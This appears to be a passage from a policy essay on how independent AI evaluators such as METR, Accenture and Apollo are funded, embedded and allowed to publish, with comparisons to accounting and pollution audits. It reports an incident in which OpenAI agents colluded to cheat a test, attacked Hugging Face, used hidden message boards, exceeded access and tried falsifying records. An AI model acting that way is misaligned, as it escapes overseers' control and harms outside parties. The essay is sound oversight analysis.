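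Finally, a legal minimum can become the most that companies are willing to do. OpenAI's compliance framework of May 2026, for example, is more tentative about outside input than its voluntary one. METR's access at Anthropic goes well beyond what American law requires, and a company might offer less if a statute specified how much was enough. The danger is greatest if a federal law sets a modest standard and also overrides state laws. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft would do this.

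Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to, and doesn't think compliance should protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that could still be sued has some reason to look for problems beyond those the law names. But it may hesitate to put them in writing, as New York's employers perhaps did. Liability therefore works better alongside a reviewer who has a right to see the evidence.

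### Who should be able to stop a release

People who accept compulsory audits may still hesitate to give a government the power to block a model. An official who wrongly blocks a useful medical model harms patients who may never know it would have helped them. A government could also use the power to punish a company it dislikes. Amodei's answer is a clear procedure that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Such a procedure takes time, however, and a model already running inside a company could do damage in the meantime. The SAFE AI Act's emergency orders would help with that, but they would also give a political appointee a very powerful tool.

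The bills also differ in what happens if the government does nothing. Under a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, a developer has to wait for approval, so an overworked regulator delays every release, even safe ones. If the government can only block releases, a model goes ahead unless someone objects in time, and an overworked regulator will miss dangerous ones. A developer that needs approval also has a reason to give evaluators what they ask for quickly, while one that needs only to avoid an objection may gain by answering slowly.

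Licensing therefore gives outside reviewers much more leverage over access, even if the government never refuses a licence. It also makes the reviewers' mistakes more serious, because customers may take approval as proof that a model is safe. A school choosing a homework chatbot could easily assume that a federal licence covered how the chatbot talks to children, when the evaluators had tested only whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

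## Can a reviewer be close enough to see and still be independent?

A school that trusts a federal licence also trusts the evaluators who advised the government. A law can give those evaluators access to the company's offices, but it can't easily stop them from growing fond of the engineers they work beside or hoping for more work from the company. Accountants have worried about this problem for much longer than AI evaluators, and their ethics codes describe it fairly precisely.

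### Five threats to independence

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which writes a code used in many countries, distinguishes two kinds of independence. Independence of mind means judging without giving in to pressures that would distort the judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would make a reasonable, informed outsider doubt the reviewer. The code names five threats:

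- **Self-interest:** the reviewer stands to gain or lose from the result, for instance by owning the company's shares.
- **Self-review:** the reviewer has to judge work that they or their colleagues did.
- **Advocacy:** the reviewer promotes the company's position so much that their objectivity suffers.
- **Familiarity:** a long or close relationship makes the reviewer too sympathetic to the staff, or too ready to accept their work.
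- **Intimidation:** real or perceived pressure deters the reviewer from judging objectively.

A threat doesn't automatically disqualify an accountant. The accountant has to ask how serious it is, remove or reduce it if possible, and otherwise turn down the work. Applied to the people who review AI systems, the five threats look roughly like this:

| Threat | Employees with shares | Ethics board members | METR | Accenture | Goodfire |
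|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | High: a delayed launch can cost them money | Low to moderate: fees and prestige | Low to moderate: no fees, but free use of models | High: money from Anthropic and a business built on its models | Unclear: depends on its commercial terms with OpenAI |
| Self-review | High if they built the safeguards | Low, unless they advised on the product | Moderate: company safety policies build on its ideas | Moderate: its consultants help clients use Claude | High if it later assesses monitoring it helped to design |
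| Advocacy | Moderate: some write the company's case for a launch | Low | Low | High: it promotes Claude to clients | Low |
| Familiarity | High | Moderate, and likely to grow | High: friends at AI companies | Moderate to high: a joint business group | High: close work with OpenAI's researchers |
| Intimidation | High: the company can fire them | Moderate: the company can ignore or disband them | Moderate: the company can end their access | Moderate: it could lose a valued partner | Moderate: OpenAI can end the work |

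Ethics board members are the most independent of the reviewers compared here, but they are also the least able to check what a company tells them. Employees know the most but are the least independent. A company could reduce one threat to the independence of its safety staff by paying them in cash instead of shares, but some strong researchers would then probably choose a better-paid job building models.

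METR faces a self-review threat that is easy to overlook. METR says on its website that it prototyped a way for developers to strengthen their safeguards as their models become more capable, and many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea. So when METR checks whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its safety policy, it is applying a kind of policy it helped to invent. The threat seems mild, since METR has little to gain from defending Anthropic's particular version.

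Companies can also define independence so that it leaves out some of these threats. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. This covers self-interest and some forms of intimidation, but not familiarity, which is probably the threat that embedding increases most. Accenture, a large firm with many other clients, could plausibly pass a test of financial dependence, but it would fail the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other business with the company.

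### Gyges's case against METR

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, responded to Dario Amodei's plan to embed METR at Anthropic, and to his comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. Gyges's answer to the title's question is no. The essay is about one evaluator and one company, but its points fit into a more general argument that closeness destroys independence:

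1. An evaluator can see what employees see only with the company's permission and the employees' help.
2. An evaluator who has friends among those employees will tend to judge their work kindly.
3. A small team can't check, or even record, most of what a large company does.
4. The company can withdraw its permission, so the evaluator has a reason to avoid findings that might provoke it.
5. A reviewer who is lenient, overstretched and afraid of losing access can't be a meaningful check.

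Gyges supports the premise about friendship by quoting METR's disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also disclosed that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges believes METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the same rules.

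Under its conflict of interest policy, METR tries to reduce conflicts and discloses the remaining ones in its reports. But readers of a general statement about social ties still have to guess how much those ties matter. METR could say in each review whether anyone on the team has a partner or close friend who worked on the document under review, and keep such people off the team. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. This seems a good idea, because it would be fairly cheap and would be useful even if the firm found nothing serious.

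The premise about staffing is partly right. Gyges cites METR's figure of about 35 employees, doubts that more than a tiny fraction work directly on evaluating models, and notes that Anthropic employs thousands. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, so "a tiny fraction" may be too harsh. However, EconoTimes reported that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices, which would be a large share of that technical staff, and METR has also agreed to work at OpenAI.

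A small team can still find important flaws. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. But two people can't show in three weeks that there are no others. Small teams are much better at disproving a company's reassuring claim than at confirming one, and regulators and the public will often want confirmation.

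In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. The money should help with its staff shortage, but if METR hires mainly from AI companies, it will bring in more people with friends there.

The premise about permission accurately describes the agreement, since Anthropic invited METR and can ask it to leave. It is less clear how much this affects METR's findings. Gyges published the essay in September, before the agreement began and before METR said in November that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. An evaluator afraid to upset its host would probably not have published that statement. But Anthropic had just publicly promised to embed evaluators, so removing METR would have been unusually embarrassing. METR had also agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. A finding that Anthropic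 should withdraw its best-selling model would test the relationship much more.

The premises give good reasons to doubt METR's independence, but they don't show that closeness itself undermines it. Gyges does not object to bank supervisors, who also work inside the companies they watch. Banks, however, can't refuse their supervisors. On this view, the mistake is letting a company choose its own supervisor, whether or not the supervisor works inside the company.

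Some of the criticism also applies more to Amodei's comparison than to METR's account of itself. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". METR's role has grown a great deal since then, so readers now have more reason to expect oversight from it.

### What distance costs

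Defenders of embedding can reply that a distant reviewer depends on the company too, because the company decides what the reviewer reads. Jurkovic and colleagues, for example, were not embedded at Anthropic but had to rely entirely on the company's report.

Other METR reviewers needed Anthropic's private figures to challenge its account of the research speedup, and they had to correspond with the company to discover the missing answer in its staff survey. In both cases a reviewer with more evidence was more willing to contradict Anthropic, the opposite of what we would expect if closeness made reviewers less independent.

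Reviewers might get some of this knowledge without the friendships. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) discusses secure enclaves, protected computing environments where outsiders can examine sensitive material without taking it away. Carly Tryens, writing on the website of AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing organisation, calls this a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing. An evaluator could run thousands of tests in an enclave without getting to know the engineers, but informal contact can be useful. The enclave would give the evaluator a chatbot's test results, while an engineer might mention over lunch that the team had quietly dropped two other tests.

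Other professions try to limit familiarity by rotating reviewers. In the United States, for example, the partner in charge of auditing a listed company must step down from that role after five years. Rotation would be hard for METR because it has so few staff, and a new reviewer would need time to learn Anthropic's systems. Anthropic's models also change so quickly that five years between rotations would be far too long.

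### Who pays the reviewer

METR relies mainly on donations and says it has accepted no funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, several large foundations, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It receives money from the UK AI Security Institute and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

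However, AI companies give METR "significant free tokens", which means free use of their models. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and companies charge customers by the token.) Gyges objects that these are worth millions of dollars and are the companies' main product. The objection seems weaker for tokens used to test the company's own model, since no one can test a model without using it. It seems stronger for the tokens METR uses in its general research and engineering, at least some of which it would otherwise presumably have to buy. METR could address the objection by publishing the value of the tokens it receives from each company and paying for those it uses for anything other than evaluation.

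Gyges also traces donations back to people with a stake in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR split off. Gyges writes that METR has mostly cut this tie but recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, which Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits there is no proof.

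Even if the suspicion is right, this is a weaker link than a fee, because an investor would have trouble rewarding a gentle review of one model through a foundation and a think tank. The larger worry is probably that METR's staff know which donors support their field and may hope for future grants. METR's ban on donations from company employees doesn't prevent this, since foundations whose funders own shares can still donate.

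Accenture's interest in Anthropic is much more direct. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained on Claude. Nine months later, Anthropic hired Accenture to evaluate its models, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years (Reuters, *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation*, 2026). If Accenture's evaluators found Claude too unreliable for hospitals, other Accenture employees might have to explain this to hospitals they had advised to buy it.

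Accenture has some reasons to be strict. It knows how businesses use Claude, and a failure at a major client would hurt its own reputation. It may also want other developers to hire its evaluators, who would be of little use if nobody believed them. But accounting firms had similar reasons to protect their reputations, and since 2002 American law has still barred them from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. An equivalent rule would make Accenture choose between evaluating Anthropic and doing much of its other business with the company.

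Stanciuc reported that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. AVERI faces the same difficulty. According to MINT Research, AVERI took no pay for its audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free model use from six companies. Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding as one way to pay for audits on a larger scale.

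In a pooled scheme, each developer would pay into a fund, and the fund would hire the evaluators. Anthropic could no longer punish a critical evaluator by cutting its fee. The industry as a whole could still reduce its payments, just as Meta can reduce future funding for its Oversight Board. A compulsory levy would solve that problem, but only a government could impose one, and the evaluators would then have to worry about pleasing the government.

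### Objections to effective altruism

Evaluators also face political objections. Effective altruism is a movement to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members give high priority to the danger of losing control of AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics had singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for their close ties to the movement and to AI companies. Some White House officials and AI executives thought existing safety groups were too close to the top companies.

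A lead investigator in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. A METR spokesperson replied that he joined after the investigation had finished. That is a reasonable answer for that investigation, provided nobody was discussing the appointment while it was under way, but it doesn't cover METR's current assessment of OpenAI's training. Accountants' rules would generally keep someone off the audit of a company whose board includes their spouse. METR should keep the investigator off the OpenAI assessment and say that it has done so.

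Curi also mentions an Anthropic employee who had recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to testing models. That is true and explains the ties, but it doesn't reduce them. A new recruit from Anthropic knows where to look for problems there, but may have to judge former colleagues' work or their own. A waiting period before reviewing a former employer would help, and METR could meanwhile use the recruit's skills at other companies.

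The complaint about effective altruism differs from Gyges's, though people sometimes make both at once. Gyges fears that METR will be too lenient towards Anthropic. Critics of effective altruism presumably fear that its members will exaggerate the danger and slow the industry down. METR's published reviews don't fit either fear very well. METR has repeatedly agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk, but has also accused the company of understating how fast its research was accelerating.

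An evaluator's beliefs influence what it chooses to examine. METR studies loss of control because its staff think it is especially important, and financial independence would not make them experts on how a chatbot affects lonely teenagers. Hiring evaluators with other priorities seems a better remedy than looking for people with no opinions about AI. Some of the alternatives in Curi's article have conflicts of their own. Booz Allen, for example, is a defence and technology contractor that already evaluates AI for clients. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which would make each reviewer a competitor of the developer it reviews.

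### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required many polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. About half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

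- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, so the plant had no control over the money.
- Other inspectors made back-checks, which means they returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, tiny airborne particles that damage the lungs. The back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

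The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they became more truthful only at the plants with the new rules. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

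Under the old rules, many of the Gujarat auditors filed false reports even though they weren't embedded in the plants. Keeping a reviewer at a distance therefore does little good if the company chooses and pays them. But the experiment tested the new rules together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

An AI scheme could copy most of this package. Suppose an independent fund assigned an evaluator to the hypothetical chatbot for teenagers, and the evaluator reported that it missed 12 mentions of self-harm per thousand test conversations. The fund could pay a second evaluator to repeat a fifth of the tests on the same version. If the second evaluator found 40 per thousand, the fund would ask both for their transcripts. Both evaluators would know about this check beforehand, and the chatbot's maker would have hired neither of them.

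Other parts of the comparison are less encouraging:

| | Gujarat | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor checks | Emissions, against a legal limit | Often a judgement about future behaviour, with no agreed measure |
| How many companies and auditors | Hundreds of plants and a market of auditing firms | About five leading developers and a few qualified evaluators |
| How long the auditor needs | Short visits | Weeks or months to learn the company's systems |
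| Who receives the report | A regulator with power to punish the plant | Often the developer and the public |

The lack of an agreed measure is probably the most serious problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A developer may report good scores on alignment tests because training taught the model to do well on them. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reports questions about the state of the science. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree about a model without either making a mistake, and a back-check could not settle who was right. Paying evaluators for agreement could make them copy each other.

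Random assignment also loses much of its value with so few evaluators. If only two organisations can assess sabotage by AI agents, both probably already know the staff at every leading developer. The fund could still choose between them, which would at least take the choice away from the company. For subjects with more potential reviewers, such as bias or the effect of chatbots on children, a scheme like Gujarat's looks more practical.

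### Comparing reviewers on the same system

A better way to test whether closeness helps or harms would be to give the same model and the same question to three teams of evaluators with different funding and access. One could be embedded in the company and paid by it, a second could be embedded but paid by an independent fund, and a third could work from outside. Each team would write its conclusions before seeing the others'. Someone outside the company could then reassess the embedded teams' evidence without knowing which team had gathered it.

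| If this happened | It would suggest |
|---|---|
| Both embedded teams found serious problems that the outside evaluator missed | Closeness adds knowledge |
| Both embedded teams found the same problems, but the company-paid team called them less serious | The company's money affects judgement |
| Both embedded teams called the problems less serious than the reader who saw only their evidence | Familiarity affects judgement, or the teams know something the evidence leaves out |

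METR's two autumn reviews of Anthropic's August report come close to such a comparison. The team with far more access disagreed more with Anthropic, but it also reviewed a different section. METR and Accenture could provide a better comparison, since both will work inside Anthropic but only Accenture does a lot of business with the company. Both would need to test at least one of the same safeguards separately, and readers would have to allow for their different skills.

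One comparison would prove little, because a team might do well by chance. Planted flaws would make the results easier to interpret. Before the evaluators arrived, a few trusted people could weaken a test copy of the chatbot so that it missed certain slang for self-harm, and record the change. If a team never mentioned the slang in its working notes, it probably lacked the access or skill to find the flaw. If the team described the flaw in its notes but left it out of its report, the company would have much more reason to worry about the team's independence.

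## Who decides what outside reviewers may publish?

If a serious flaw appears in evaluators' notes but not in their published report, the evaluators may have been afraid to report it, or the company may have removed it. METR's and Apollo's agreements with AI developers let the developers remove some information before publication, often for good reasons.

Suppose an evaluator finds that the hypothetical chatbot for teenagers fails to detect talk of self-harm when users phrase it in certain ways. Publishing those phrases would be the best proof, since any parent or researcher could try them. It would also show teenagers how to discuss self-harm without setting off the filter. Publishing how the company trained the filter would help other researchers judge how hard the flaw is to fix, but it would also save a rival months of work.

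Anthropic has given both kinds of reason for withholding evidence, and counts facts about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. But a company with something to hide could give the same reasons, and the public can't check them without seeing what was withheld. The reasons are weaker for some subjects. If a company's chatbot served speakers of a regional dialect badly, publishing examples of its poor answers would help hardly anyone attack it, so the company would have little excuse for removing them.

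### Vetoes, redactions and the right to mention them

A veto lets the company block a whole report or a particular conclusion. Anthropic had this power over the review of its August risk report that METR published on October 20. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review, though they made minor changes in response to its comments. Their statement is reassuring about this review, but readers cannot learn from it whether companies have blocked other reviews, or whether evaluators have left criticisms out of a draft because they expected trouble.

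A redaction right lets the company remove particular information from a report but not block the rest. A right to delete customers' names would barely affect a report on the chatbot, but a right to delete any non-public information can work much like a veto. It could in principle cover almost everything an embedded evaluator learns, including the conclusion, since the failure rate of an unreleased chatbot is non-public.

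In return, evaluators can negotiate the right to disclose that the company removed something. Without that right, the company could delete the list of phrases and readers would never know it had existed. Evaluators can also negotiate the right to explain how the removal affects the findings. They could then write that the missing list was the main evidence for the conclusion, or that it was one example among many. Readers would probably trust the report much more if the list was only one example.

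METR has used this last right for some time. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from the company, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He wrote that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions. METR's more recent reports include a summary of redactions near the top.

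In March 2026, METR also judged whether a company's redactions were reasonable. Anthropic had made five redactions in connection with its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR (2026) thought that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic gave public safety as its reason for the fifth redaction, and METR would have added operational security. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would disadvantage Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about some of the information in one of them. This is useful evidence that a developer can redact in good faith, but it covers only five passages, and METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for its work.

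### The August investigation at OpenAI

The Hugging Face breach put more strain on these arrangements, because OpenAI had much more to be embarrassed about. On August 26, 2026, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by its employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra and by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had worked together to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

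OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions on July 29. The day before, METR had published a proposal on how outsiders could investigate such incidents and share what they found. Six of the questions closely resembled ones in that proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was reasonable, although the answer could also shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

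The agreement left out three other topics from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, or the quality of the company's own inquiry and planned fixes.

OpenAI set the dates too. The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to an internal system that day. The investigators could not check this claim under the agreed scope. OpenAI chose July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day, and the transcripts supported this. But agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May, and they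 kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13. None of the seven questions concerned the warnings that OpenAI's staff had missed, which the company described in its own report.

Control over scope is therefore also a form of control over publication. It is harder to notice than a visible redaction, because readers can't tell which questions were off limits unless the evaluators list them, as METR did here in some detail.

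The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI and ended up spending six, over three visits:

| Visit in 2026 | Purpose |
|---|---|
| July 29–31 | The investigation as originally planned |
| August 5–6 | Clarifying how OpenAI had put together its data, after questions in a first private report, and running more experiments |
| August 15–16 | Examining a fuller set of transcripts, after a second private report described gaps |

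By the end, the three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They couldn't read all of this in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it and warned that these were often unreliable. METR estimated that its free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis was worth about $400,000. The investigators could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

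The two extra visits suggest that the right to describe limitations gives reviewers some influence before publication as well as after it. When the investigators wrote that their data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied more, which gave them better evidence. The company may have wanted a better investigation, and METR praised its openness. It may also have wanted to avoid public criticism over missing transcripts.

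#### What OpenAI could change

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to find wording that would tell readers about each redaction, and METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

The most visible restriction concerned the agents' reasoning. The private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of it word for word, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only thirty in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. This is a sensible compromise, but a paraphrase is weak evidence of a motive. A single word can change whether a passage shows an intent to deceive, so readers have to trust METR's wording.

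OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response METR made corrections and some changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. OpenAI wrote its own report, which drew partly on the investigation. METR didn't see that report before it came out and had no remit to check its claims. Only OpenAI, then, had a chance to influence the other's account of the breach. A reader who knew that METR had spent six days at OpenAI might easily assume that METR had approved both reports.

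In a footnote, METR is unusually candid about a subtler influence on its report. Its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. This affected judgement calls they made during drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its substantive claims.

The admission is hard to weigh because METR doesn't identify the judgement calls. The report describes hundreds of agents knowingly taking part in an attack, and others experimenting with ways to falsify their own records, so if METR softened anything, it was probably the emphasis and not the main findings. But emphasis influences what journalists and legislators take from a long technical document, and OpenAI had a say in that as well. Critics usually have to infer a company's influence over invited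 reviewers from who pays whom, but here the footnote confirms it.

The arrangement at OpenAI compares poorly with air-crash investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) chooses its own questions and can compel an airline to hand over evidence. The airline and the aircraft's manufacturer lend it experts and may comment, but the NTSB writes the report. It doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate, so a harsh report won't keep it away from the next crash.

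Even the NTSB can't publish everything. American law bars it from releasing cockpit sound recordings, for example, though it publishes the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. That resembles the limit on quoting the agents' reasoning, except that Congress made the rule and the NTSB decides what is relevant, whereas OpenAI decided how much the public could read about an investigation of itself. But METR's investigators published within four weeks of reaching their agreement, while a major crash investigation often takes more than a year, long enough for several new AI models to appear.

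### The November assessment at Anthropic

METR was already working on its assessment of Anthropic when the OpenAI report came out. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

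METR's headline finding is that Anthropic's recent progress was roughly twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

Readers can examine part of the evidence. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to such tests than its competitors'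 are.

Someone with only these figures could reasonably believe that progress had doubled, or that it had sped up only a little. METR had seen much more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that the redactions targeted "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

This reason deserves to be taken seriously, because if AI development is already dangerously fast, publishing a leading company's methods could make it faster. But the same redactions protected Anthropic's commercial lead. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was planning to list its shares later that month, in what could have been the biggest such offering ever. The company might well have deleted the same passages whether it was thinking only of safety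 or only of its share price.

METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material. It did this in the section on its process, with a table listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR describes every redaction that mattered to the conclusions either in that table or at the relevant point in the text. Some of the redacted evidence was hard even to describe without revealing it.

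A table like this lets readers see which parts of an argument they have to take on trust. In a report on the chatbot for teenagers, one row might list user logs the evaluators relied on but couldn't publish, and another might list test conversations they could publish. A parent could then give more weight to claims that rest on the conversations. The table couldn't help the parent decide whether the logs supported the evaluators' conclusion.

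#### A verdict without the evidence

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out one of the gaps. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR's conclusion probably matters more than the headline figure for predicting the next two years, and it is harder for the public to check.

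Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That could be right, since METR found the hidden evidence more informative. But METR also acknowledged that much of it was ambiguous, so an outsider who saw everything might end up more uncertain. Brinsa attributes the twofold estimate to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, which suggests that the staff did not all agree even with access to the full evidence.

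Brinsa complains that "the public got the verdict without the evidence". This is normal in some fields. Investors rarely see an accountant's working papers, but they accept the audit because accountants broadly agree on what counts as revenue and how to check it. In an essay of September 2026, Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, argued that nothing like this exists for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. She therefore thinks that the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", and that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement.

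This seems to be the strongest argument against leaving the evidence with a few trusted evaluators. Researchers who disagree about what a piece of evidence means need to see it, and keeping it secret makes it harder for them to agree on a method. The ambiguity of METR's evidence from Anthropic supports Cotra on this point.

Without redactions, there may have been no report. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer of them but accepts them if the investigation couldn't have happened otherwise. METR could still publish its disagreement with Anthropic's position on its early warning threshold, and it described every redaction that was important to that judgement. This is a large improvement on a year earlier, when outsiders had little besides the company's word, though it depended on Anthropic's willingness to allow METR to publish its conclusions.

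### Newer terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced narrower redaction rights on October 15. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it can't veto METR's publications and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and information about the architecture of its models. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports that the company has no veto.

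The November 5 assessment was still published under the broader right to remove any non-public information, probably because METR began the work in August, before the new terms existed. Only a later report can show how much difference the categories make.

Apollo has described its terms with OpenAI in a thread that Mowshowitz reproduces. Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training encouraged bad behaviour and one on tests, internal use and how easily OpenAI could detect such behaviour. Each will include the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

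| Arrangement | What the company may remove | What the evaluators may tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic, published October 20 | Anything, including the whole review | Whether the company removed anything |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | Any non-public information | A description in wording both sides accept, and whether anything important is missing without one |
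| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November | Any non-public information | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on them |
| METR at Anthropic, terms of October 15 | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | What kind of redactions they are, and whether they are justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

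Anthropic's October terms look better for readers than Apollo's terms at OpenAI, mainly because the categories of permitted redaction are easier to check. METR can see whether a deleted sentence contains customer data, whereas Apollo would have to judge why OpenAI wanted a sentence removed. Almost any unfavourable finding about an unreleased model includes some confidential detail, so OpenAI could object to the detail without mentioning the finding. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a redaction at least lets it warn readers that its published evidence looks weaker or more reassuring than what it saw.

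The narrow categories could still cover important information. Suppose Anthropic built a model whose architecture made its reasoning much harder to monitor. METR could presumably report that monitoring had become less reliable, but Anthropic could remove the explanation. Other researchers would then struggle to judge how serious the problem was or whether other companies had it too.

#### Conversations with staff

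The terms differ more sharply over what evaluators learn from employees. According to Сизов, Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

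There is a case for this rule. Employees misremember things, repeat rumours and speculate about projects they don't work on. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had skipped a safety test when the team had only renamed it, a report that repeated the claim would be unfair to OpenAI and embarrassing for Apollo. A good investigator would look for a second source even without the rule.

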